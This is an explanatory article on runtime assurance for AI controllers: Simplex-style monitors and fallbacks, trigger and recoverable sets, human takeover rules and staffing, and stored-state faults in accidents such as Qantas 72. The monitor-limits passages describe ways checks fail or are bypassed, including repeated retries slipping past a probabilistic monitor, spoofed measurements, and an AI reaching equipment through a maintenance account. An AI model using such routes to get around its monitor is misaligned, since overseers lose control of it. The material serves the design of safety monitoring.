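An AI that has stopped is easier to detect than one that is still sending plausible but wrong commands on time. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested ways to detect such commands in a driving simulator. They inserted faults into a car's high-level commands to make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run short of its fuel budget, none of which has to cause a collision. They ran each monitoring method 108 times.

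Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. A monitor that watched only for driving hazards left that figure unchanged and detected none of the mission faults. Another, which compared the car's current situation with the mission rules, had a detection rate of 41%, but mission success stayed at 44% because it often intervened after the mission had deteriorated badly. A monitor that simulated the consequences of each command before the car carried it out raised success to 73%, though it still missed many faults. The commands came from a simple rule-based planner in most of the tests, so the percentages may not carry over to a real car with a learned planner. Monitors would probably still miss faults there, because a monitor can only detect violations of rules that someone gave it. In a server hall with a tank of stored cold water, for example, a monitor with rules only for temperature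 would not detect an AI that kept every temperature within limits all morning but used up the water needed for the afternoon.

Another method is to predict what the AI's commands should do and compare the prediction with what happens. Single readings are noisy, so monitors often smooth the error, which delays detection. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), on competing control programs in mobile networks, gives a formula for the delay. At each step, the monitor multiplies its old smoothed error by β and adds (1 − β) times the latest error. If a steady error m begins and the alarm threshold is L, the number of steps before the alarm is

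n = ln(1 − L/m) / ln β, rounded up

With β = 0.9 and an error twice the threshold, detection takes n = 7 comparisons. That is 35 minutes at one comparison every five minutes, which is too slow for an 8-minute limit, but only 70 seconds at one every 10 seconds. Lowering β also shortens the delay but makes the monitor more sensitive to a single bad reading.

A system can detect a fault and still fail to recover from it. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes tests on AI agents, programs that work through a problem in steps and use software tools. The system detected instability in 7% of runs without a dedicated monitor and in 79% with one. Even with the monitor, the agent recovered in only 3% of the detected cases, because the evidence it was working from stayed corrupted. The monitor therefore has to intervene while recovery is still possible,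 and how late it can do so depends on the fallback.

### The Simplex architecture, step by step

The Simplex architecture, the form of runtime assurance behind the aircraft standard F3269, bases the trigger on what the fallback can do. In a typical design, the same sequence repeats in every control cycle:

1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The fallback computes its own command from the same situation.
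3. The monitor checks whether the AI's command could put the system beyond the fallback's reach before the next check.
4. If it couldn't, the switch passes the AI's command to the equipment. Otherwise, it passes the fallback's command.

The monitor doesn't use any information about how the AI reached its decision, so operators can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the safety proof, as long as the monitor, the fallback and the equipment stay the same. The design is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes it the runtime layer of a research agenda for machines that use large general-purpose AI models.

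Hobbs and colleagues describe a real switchover. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS, the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the complex controller, and the fallback was one fixed manoeuvre. Pilots trusted the manoeuvre partly because it resembled what they had trained to do.

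### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The monitor's check depends on three sets of conditions. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, defines them for mobile networks, but they apply to any plant:

- The *safe set* contains the conditions in which no safety limit is broken.
- The recoverable set, as defined earlier, contains the conditions that the fallback can still handle.
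- The *trigger set* contains the conditions in which the monitor leaves the AI in control. Leaving this set triggers the switchover.

The trigger set must lie inside the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set. Terms vary between authors. Hobbs and colleagues call the outer set the "constraint set" and the recoverable set the "safe set."

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 4 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor decides to switch. The car travels 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it starts to slow down and 15² / (2 × 4) = 28.1 metres while braking, so the fallback needs 35.6 metres to stop the car.

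The trigger distance has to be longer, because a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds can take that long to detect that the car is too close, and the AI may be accelerating at the time. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for the full 0.6 seconds, the car covers 9.5 metres, reaches 16.8 m/s, and then needs another 35.3 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore take over when the gap falls to about 45 metres.

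| Set | Gap to the obstacle at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| Safe | More than 0 m |
| Recoverable | At least 35.6 m |
| Trigger | At least 45 m |

At 15 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle, the car is in the safe set because it hasn't hit anything, but this fallback can no longer prevent the crash. Al-Eryani writes that confusing the safe set with the recoverable set is a common error in practice. Similarly, if all cooling stops when the invented hall is at 31 °C, the hall is still within its 32 °C limit, but a chiller that needs five minutes can't keep it there.

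The recoverable set depends on the fallback and shrinks if the fallback gets weaker. With worn brakes, for example, the car needs a longer gap. Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more power over the system than the AI it replaces, because otherwise it can't undo what the AI did. If the AI can shut down two chillers at once, a fallback that can start only one is too weak.

Designers need to choose the interval between checks as carefully as the distances. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a computer proof system at NASA to verify Simplex designs for drones, including one drone following another. Their proof treats the AI as a black box and includes the longest time between checks. While working on the proof, they found that this interval must also be no longer than the time the drone takes to brake from its top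 speed to its minimum speed.

For a car on a straight road, engineers can calculate the recoverable set with one line of arithmetic. With more variables, they can either calculate a recoverable region in advance, which makes the check at runtime fast but usually overcautious, or simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during each cycle. Simulation adapts to changing conditions but takes computing power and becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* combines the two methods. It also uses several fallbacks that can recover from different conditions, which together let the AI operate in a wider range of conditions.

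### Black-Box Simplex and Neural Simplex

A standard Simplex design needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe, and that proof is hard when the equipment behaves in complicated ways. Black-Box Simplex, designed by Mehmood and colleagues, instead checks the fallback's plan during operation. The AI proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a complete plan that ends in a safe state. For a car, the plan might be to follow the AI's command for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill.

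A decision module simulates the whole of each new plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it is unsafe, late or missing, the module keeps the rest of the old plan. The module then sends the equipment the next command from the stored plan. When a plan runs out, its last command stays in force, so each plan must end in a condition that is safe to hold indefinitely, such as standing still.

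The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so by induction the system always has one. This holds even if both controllers produce nonsense or stop. In one simulation, neural networks flying a group of F-16s caused a collision when they had direct control. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

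A module could keep the system safe by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove under what conditions the AI keeps control throughout. Its commands must always be recoverable, the second controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. Few real systems will meet all three, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

Neural Simplex is a version of Simplex for learned controllers. In the original design, the fallback stayed in charge once it had taken over. Neural Simplex retrains the AI to avoid the kind of command that caused the switchover and can then return control to it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes communication from the safe controller to the complex one as limited to low-level control, and proposes closer cooperation in perception, the part of a system that interprets sensor data. Retraining should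 reduce the number of switchovers, but the monitor is still needed because the retrained AI can make new mistakes.

### When the monitor can't see clearly

In the car example, the monitor knows the exact speed and distance. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when it doesn't.

Al-Eryani considers an attacker who controls some of the monitor's measurements, such as reports from mobile phones in a network. The remaining measurements must be enough to show whether the system is near the safety boundary. If they aren't, the attacker can make a dangerous situation look exactly like a harmless one, and no amount of computing power will let the monitor tell them apart. The monitor can still preserve safety by switching to the fallback whenever its readings are consistent with a dangerous situation, but the attacker can then force a switchover at will. Adding a few sensors that the attacker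 can't influence may help more than adding many that the attacker can. Faulty sensors, such as the miscalibrated thermometers in Luo's trials, can cause similar problems without an attacker.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, put a limit on what any monitor can do with incomplete information. Suppose a command is safe in situation A and unsafe in situation B. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of approving an unsafe command in B, and β the highest acceptable probability of refusing the useful command in A. Let δ measure how different the two situations look to the monitor, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Then

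α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose a command is safe in situation A but unsafe in situation B, and the two situations look identical to the monitor. If the monitor refuses the command in A at most 10% of the time, it must approve it in B at least 90% of the time. The designer can add a sensor that tells the situations apart, allow only commands that are safe in both, or use the fallback whenever the monitor can't distinguish them.

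Wan and colleagues also found a weakness in monitors that test proposals one at a time. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe commands, and the AI tries again after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals, it is about 92%. Many AI systems routinely generate several options and use the first that passes, so this can happen without any attempt to deceive. The remedy is to work out the whole set of permitted commands from the sensor readings before looking at any proposal. If that set contains no unsafe command, retrying adds no risk.

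### What the guarantees assume

The safety proofs depend on assumptions that an engineer has to check at each site. Slagel and colleagues assume that the monitor detects trouble early enough and that the fallback is trustworthy. Wan and colleagues add that the AI must have no way to reach the equipment except through the monitor. If the cooling AI can also change settings through a maintenance account, those changes bypass the monitor and the guarantee no longer applies.

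The model of the equipment must also be accurate enough. Mehmood and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption because conventional control theory makes it too. But the conditions that cause an AI to fail may also make the model wrong. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 64 metres to stop from 15 m/s, so a monitor set to intervene at 45 metres acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that include a range of uncertainty, which makes the monitor intervene earlier.

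The monitor and the fallback must also survive whatever stops the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that plain duplication is still vulnerable to shared faults and design errors. This is a reason to use a different, simpler backup, but even a simpler program stops if it runs on the same computer as the AI and that computer loses power. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) advises engineers to examine shared sensors, power, processors, communication, memory and timing before relying on such a design.

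The guarantee may not cover what the operator cares about most. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned controller with a fallback and proves, under stated conditions, that the system reaches its goal and stays there. It also states that the method doesn't detect or prevent violations of limits along the way. Such a guarantee could ensure that the hall eventually returns to 24 °C but still allow the servers to overheat first.

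### Smooth transfer

A sudden change of command can wear out equipment, interrupt other components or throw passengers forward, even when the new command is correct. Some simple controllers cause such a jump when they take over because they store a running sum of past errors, which they use to correct for steady disturbances. While the AI is in control, this sum can keep growing because the controller's output has no effect.

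Suppose a fallback controller opens a cooling valve by 5% for each degree that the hall is too warm, plus its accumulated sum. At switchover, the hall is 2 °C too warm and the AI has the valve 40% open. If the sum has grown to 60% while the controller was idle, the valve jumps to 70%. To prevent this, the controller can set the sum to 30% at switchover, which engineers call "bumpless transfer". Its output is then 10% + 30% = 40%, and the valve moves gradually from there.

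Starting the fallback from the AI's last command and adjusting gradually works well after a crash, when that command was probably sensible. If the monitor switched because the AI was deciding badly, this method keeps the system close to a bad command for a while. In that case, the fallback should move to its own command as fast as the equipment safely allows.

The system usually moves to a preset value gradually, in a ramp. Lowering the water temperature from 22 °C to 18 °C at 0.1 °C a minute takes 40 minutes and avoids driving every chiller to full power at once. The delay has to fit within the time to harm. If the car's brakes build up evenly over one second instead of acting at full strength immediately, the car needs another 7.3 metres to stop, and the trigger distance must include that extra distance.

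Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that change the AI's command only as much as safety requires, which avoids a hard switch. These filters give smoother control but need more computing, and the plant still needs a separate fallback for when the AI sends no commands.

### Preventing rapid switching

Suppose the hall's fallback takes over at 26 °C and gives control back as soon as the temperature falls below 26 °C. The fallback cools the hall to 25.9 °C, the AI returns and lets it warm to 26 °C, and the fallback takes over again. Each cycle may start and stop a chiller, and a restart limit like the one in Luo's trials could leave that chiller unavailable when the hall needs cooling.

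The simplest way to prevent repeated switching is to leave a gap between the thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. The fallback might take over at 26 °C and keep control until the hall is below 24 °C. Another way is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and some other systems wait for a person to reset them. The proof by Slagel and colleagues requires, at a minimum, that the condition for letting the AI take control already be true whenever the fallback can release it.

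A minimum waiting time, or dwell time, also helps, but only if it is longer than the delay in the control loop. Otherwise, control can switch again before the last change has had a visible effect. *Taming the Agentic RAN (2026)* applies this rule to AI agents that share control of a mobile network. Its experiment had an estimated loop delay of about 7 seconds, mostly because the agents acted only every 5 seconds, so the dwell time was 8 seconds. The test software would not start if the dwell time was shorter than the estimated delay. In the hall, a chiller needs 5 minutes to reach full output, so the dwell time should be longer than that.

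The wait should apply only to giving control back to the AI. If the AI fails again a few seconds after it returns, the fallback must take over at once.

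## When the fallback is a person

A fallback program can start work as soon as it has control, but a person first has to notice the alarm, stop what they are doing and work out what is happening. To take over well, they need a warning, enough time, an accurate picture of the situation and well-practised skills. If many machines may need help at the same moment, the organisation running them also needs enough people.

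### How long a takeover takes

The table details two hypothetical takeovers. In one, a driver is reading a message while the car steers itself. In the other, an engineer on call at home can control the server hall remotely.

| Step | Driver | Engineer on call |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 second | 2 minutes |
| Get to the controls | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Work out what is happening | 4 seconds | 10 minutes |
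| Act, and wait for the action to take effect | 1 second | 5 minutes |
| Total | 8 seconds | 20 minutes |

Twenty minutes is fast enough for the slow rise in the hall's load, which allows 40 minutes, but too slow for a total loss of cooling, which allows 8.

In both cases, the longest step is understanding the situation. This step is easy to overlook, because a log records when the engineer connected but not when the engineer understood the problem. The remote staff who connected to the Cruise robotaxi, for example, would have had to realise that a woman was underneath it before they could know it should stop.

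A good alarm shortens this step. In the hall, it could give the reason the AI stopped, the AI's last commands, the chillers that are running, and the minutes left before the hall reaches its limit. It should also list anything the AI was correcting for, such as the miscalibrated sensors in Luo's trials.

### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

Cars with an automated lane keeping system steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while the driver looks away from the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, a set of approval rules from the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, covers these systems. Its takeover sequence has five steps:

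1. The system issues a "transition demand", a warning that tells the driver to take over. If it can foresee the need, for example at the end of a motorway, it must warn early enough to stop the car before that point if nobody responds.
2. Built-in displays that the driver was using for other activities switch off at once, a measure that UNECE describes as a way to prevent misunderstanding or misuse.
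3. The system keeps driving while it waits, and makes the warning more insistent after at most four seconds.
4. If the driver hasn't taken over, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the warning started.
5. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

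The driver gets the ten seconds only if the system can still drive. If the car or the system has a severe fault, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. The driver is therefore the fallback for problems that leave the system working, such as the end of a suitable road, and an automatic stop handles the others. The automatic stop is also the fallback when the driver has fallen ill or asleep.

A driver who responds within ten seconds may still not understand the traffic. The system can detect hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, but not whether the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

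UNECE has since raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h in the rules. The new maximum is 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules. The amendments, which took effect in January 2023, also added provisions on lane changes, the minimum risk manoeuvre, emergency vehicles and data collection. The higher limit matters for anyone who relies on the driver. The following distances assume a constant speed for ten seconds and then steady braking at 4 m/s².

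| Speed | Distance during the warning | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

At the higher speed, the system must drive safely for about half a kilometre after it signals the driver to take over. The driver gets no more time to respond than at the lower speed, although the traffic is moving more than twice as fast.

Associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers made a more recent proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) dates to 3 July 2026. It mainly concerns approval procedures, such as giving authorities in other countries 30 days to comment before an approval, and would not give drivers more time.

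### Does skill fade when an AI does the work?

Some of the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

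Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to allow for doctors getting used to the tool.

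The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping.

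The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

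The results with the AI on are another reason for caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Randomised trials usually find that such tools raise the rate. Either the doctors had become less attentive in all their examinations, or something unrelated to skill had lowered both rates. The fall was also uneven, at 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the fourteen male doctors, so a few people account for much of it. Rates fell most at the centres where they were originally highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

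Some differences between the groups count against these objections. The second group included more men and more sedated patients, and Budzyń and colleagues expected both to raise the detection rate.

Two other studies did not find a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used an AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The trial covered 5,013 examinations and counted those with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

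| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the uncertainty is wide. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

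Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed an AI in half the examination rooms of one Japanese centre (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). Over three years, doctors' detection of adenomas without the AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results don't necessarily conflict. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work by doctors who still used the AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI had gone. Pedersen's group suggests that a loss in performance may disappear after doctors stop using the tool. If so, manual performance would be weakest during a short outage, because staff would still have the habits they formed with the AI, and it might recover after a supplier withdrew the AI for good.

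None of these studies tested a sudden takeover. The doctors did the whole examination themselves, including the physical work, with or without the AI. An operator who only watches a screen for months gets much less practice and may lose more skill than the doctors did, though the colonoscopy results can't show how much more.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis from Waymo stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

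Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that they should proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests arrived at around the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

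The AI was still running in the cars, and most of the requests probably had a simple answer, but there were too few people to give it. Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but a small test can reveal little about a large failure. The stopped cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), staff may need to free particular cars first to let others out. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car as a separate case. If requests are answered in order of arrival, a car at the front of a blocked street could wait behind dozens of less important requests.

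Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests to remote workers, but it also removes some human checks. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often those workers stopped cars from making mistakes. Waymo's account doesn't include that figure, the size of the team or the length of the delays.

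Roy (2025), in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, reported for Reuters that California regulators were looking into the incident. Koopman, quoted in an Insurance Journal article of the same title (2025), wants regulators to require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads and the mobile network connecting the cars to remote staff.

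### How simultaneous requests overload a team

The figures in this example are invented, not Waymo's. A company has 1,000 cars, and each needs help once every five hours on average. That makes 200 requests an hour. If each takes 90 seconds to answer, the work keeps five people busy. The company keeps eight on duty, to be safe.

On an ordinary day, this is more than enough. If requests arrive independently, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 5 seconds, with no wait for five out of six requests.

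Now suppose a power cut stops 300 cars at junctions where the traffic lights are out, and all of them request confirmation at once. Eight people can answer eight cars every 90 seconds, so they need 38 rounds, and the last of the 300 gets its answer after 57 minutes. The other 700 cars keep sending a total of 140 ordinary requests an hour, which join the back of the queue, so the queue takes about 100 minutes to clear.

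Even that is optimistic, because a car that gets its answer drives on and three minutes later may reach another junction where the traffic lights are out. If it sends another request, the queue lasts until the power returns or the company takes the cars off the road.

The average rate was a poor basis for staffing because the requests did not all have separate causes.

| Change | Time until the last of the 300 cars can proceed |
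|---|---|
| None | 57 minutes |
| Three times as many staff | About 20 minutes |
| Answers take 30 seconds instead of 90 | 19 minutes |
| Only one car in ten needs to ask | 6 minutes |
| Three times as many staff, and one car in ten asks | 3 minutes |

Cutting the number of requests helps far more than tripling the staff. The company could also let one worker answer every car in the area at once, with an instruction such as "treat dark lights as four-way stops". That takes 90 seconds, but a wrong answer affects 300 cars. Police officers were directing traffic at some junctions in San Francisco, so a general instruction would have to allow for them.

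### What operators can do

Staff need to work manually at regular intervals, and someone has to measure how well they do it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal with the same title as the Polish study, recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or in a simulator. They also recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. They argue that doctors naturally practise less at whatever a tool does reliably and turn to other tasks, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is missing or wrong.

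The Polish results suggest that practice alone may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors there did almost half their examinations without it, far more manual work than most operators would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If the loss was real, the separate measurements are at least as important as the practice, because they would reveal it. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and call for rigorous trials.

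In the invented hall, operators could run the chillers by hand for one shift a month, with the AI ready to resume. Some of those shifts should fall in hot weather. The supervisor could record how far the temperature strayed and how long each correction took, then compare the figures with earlier shifts. Running the chillers by hand would use some extra electricity.

Manual shifts don't practise the takeover, because staff know when they start. Operators also need drills in which the AI stops at a time the staff don't expect, with a second person ready to step in. Each drill should record each step in the takeover table separately, because a better alarm won't help if an engineer takes three minutes to connect with an expired password. One successful takeover is weak evidence that the next will work. Some drills should cover a loss at every site at once, which an operator can rehearse without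 stopping anything by sending staff simulated requests at the rate a real failure would produce.

For staffing, the relevant figure is the number of sites that could need a person in the worst hour. Let N be that number and s the time one person must spend on each. Let T be the time to harm, and w the part of it that goes on reaching the controls and waiting for an action to take effect. The number of people needed is at least

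n = N × s / (T − w), rounded up

Suppose the AI runs ten halls like the invented one and stops in all of them as the load rises. Each hall has 40 minutes. The engineer needs 5 minutes to notice the alarm and connect, then 10 minutes for each hall, and a chiller takes 5 minutes to reach full output. That leaves 30 minutes to work on the halls, so one engineer can save three. For all ten, n = 10 × 10 / (40 − 10) = 3.3, so the company needs four people. If each hall needed help only once a month, at unrelated times, one engineer would have seemed like plenty.

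These people must also be available and awake. If the specification lets the fallback run for 72 hours, one position needs nine eight-hour shifts. If the AI is withdrawn permanently, covering one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time employees, without allowing for holidays and illness.

Few companies will pay four engineers to wait for a rare failure. A company can instead reduce the need for people in the first hour. An automatic fallback can start a spare chiller in every hall, or the company can refuse new computing jobs so that the heat takes longer to do harm. The engineers can then start with the halls where the temperature is still rising.

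## Stored settings and readings that mislead a fallback

An automatic fallback can act before any engineer connects, but it relies on numbers already in its memory. If those numbers are wrong, it can do harm while following its program exactly. The clearest examples are accidents involving an airliner, a spacecraft and a drone, none of which had an AI in control. Their programs misused stored values in ways that didn't depend on what had been in control before, so a fallback for an AI can make the same mistakes.

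### Kinds of stored state and their faults

Most of the numbers that a fallback reads belong to one of five kinds. The examples are for the invented server hall.

| Kind | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading | The air was at 24 °C at 14:05 | The hall has warmed since |
| Preset | Cool the water to 18 °C if the AI stops | Engineers chose 18 °C for chillers that the site has replaced |
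| Schedule | Run an extra chiller on weekdays from noon | Customers now run their heaviest jobs at night |
| Map or position | Sensor 12 is in row C | Staff moved the sensor to row F |
| Learned summary | Sensor 12 reads 0.8 °C too low | A technician fitted a new sensor |

Stored state also includes old program versions and AI agents' notes and task lists, but numbers alone can cause an accident.

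All five kinds can be stale. A stale value is hard to detect because the memory itself is working correctly, and the error shows up only when the value is checked against current conditions. Other faults can mislead a fallback from the first day. A value is corrupted if something altered it by accident. It is misplaced if the number is right but is stored at the wrong memory address or has the wrong label. A program can also treat a stored value as live data. For example, if a failed thermometer keeps sending its last reading, the fallback receives a new message every few seconds containing an old temperature.

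### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose down without a command from its pilots. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, states that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured.

The flight computers used the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the computers push the nose down to prevent it. Three units supplied the angle. The computers normally averaged units 1 and 2, and compared all three to detect a fault. If unit 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle of the three readings, the computers followed these rules:

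1. They stopped using the current readings and worked with the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the disagreement lasted more than 1 second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight and later used the other two.
3. If it was shorter, they took a new average of units 1 and 2 when the 1.2 seconds ended. They didn't compare this first sample with unit 3 or limit how far it could jump.
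4. They then returned to normal operation, which limited how fast the value could change.

That day, unit 1 began sending brief false readings, called spikes. The manufacturer later ran simulations to find which readings could have produced the recorded movement of the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the aircraft. The following sequence matched the first dive.

| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle used by the computers |
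|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | About 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | A spike begins and soon ends | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, from a second spike | 2.3° | About 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal again | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The first spike was too short for the computers to reject unit 1, and the second was present when they stopped using the remembered value. The average of 50.6° and 2.3° is about 26°, which would have meant an imminent stall. Two protective functions responded and together moved the elevators by 10°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

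The remembered value did no harm, because 2.3° was still about right 1.2 seconds later. The weakness was that the computers treated the next reading as sound only because the memory period had ended. If they had compared the three units again at that moment, 50.6° would have stood out against two readings near 2.3°.

Airbus originally planned to use the same method as in its smaller A320, which had no memory period. On a test flight in December 1991, units 2 and 3 briefly gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. The sensors for units 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the aircraft, so the same airflow can cause errors in both. Airbus then added the 1.2-second memory period, which it considered the longest time the aircraft could rely on a remembered angle while manoeuvring. It also required a new reading before another memory period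 could begin. This prevented the aircraft from flying on an old value indefinitely, but the computers accepted the new reading without checking it.

According to the ATSB, many of the spikes occurred because unit 1's processor sometimes combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The investigators couldn't determine why. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight, and it had concluded that the method could handle a fault in any single unit.

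After the first dive, internal checks removed the first flight computer from its controlling role. The computers that took over used the same rules, and a second dive came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first. A duplicate fallback has the same weakness as the system it replaces if it handles stored values in the same way.

The investigators know of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours on these aircraft, so the method was very reliable. A test could have found the flaw only by producing two spikes with the right spacing. Airbus nevertheless removed the memory period. The ATSB reports that the revised method still averages units 1 and 2, but adds consistency checks and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings oscillate. It says Airbus also reviewed how the computers process the units' other data and changed several of those methods.

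The check for oscillation matters for other monitors too. A monitor that responds only to faults lasting a full second never responds to half-second faults, however many there are. In the invented hall, a network link that fails for 15 seconds in every minute is down a quarter of the time but never causes three missed heartbeats in a row. The monitor should also count the heartbeats missed each hour.

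### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor on 2 November 2006, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the probable cause to an error five months earlier involving the settings for contingency mode, the fallback the spacecraft entered after a fault.

The spacecraft had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated the direction the main antenna should point in contingency mode, but they updated the two systems at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but it showed up in a later memory readout. In June 2006, the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses, which disabled the limits on how far the solar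 panels could turn and corrupted the antenna direction for contingency mode.

The damage had no visible effect until 2 November, when a routine command moved the solar panels. Without the limits, one panel drove against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection program wrongly registered the panel as stuck and put the spacecraft into contingency mode, in a position that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power program treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery couldn't supply the full load, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers couldn't see what was happening.

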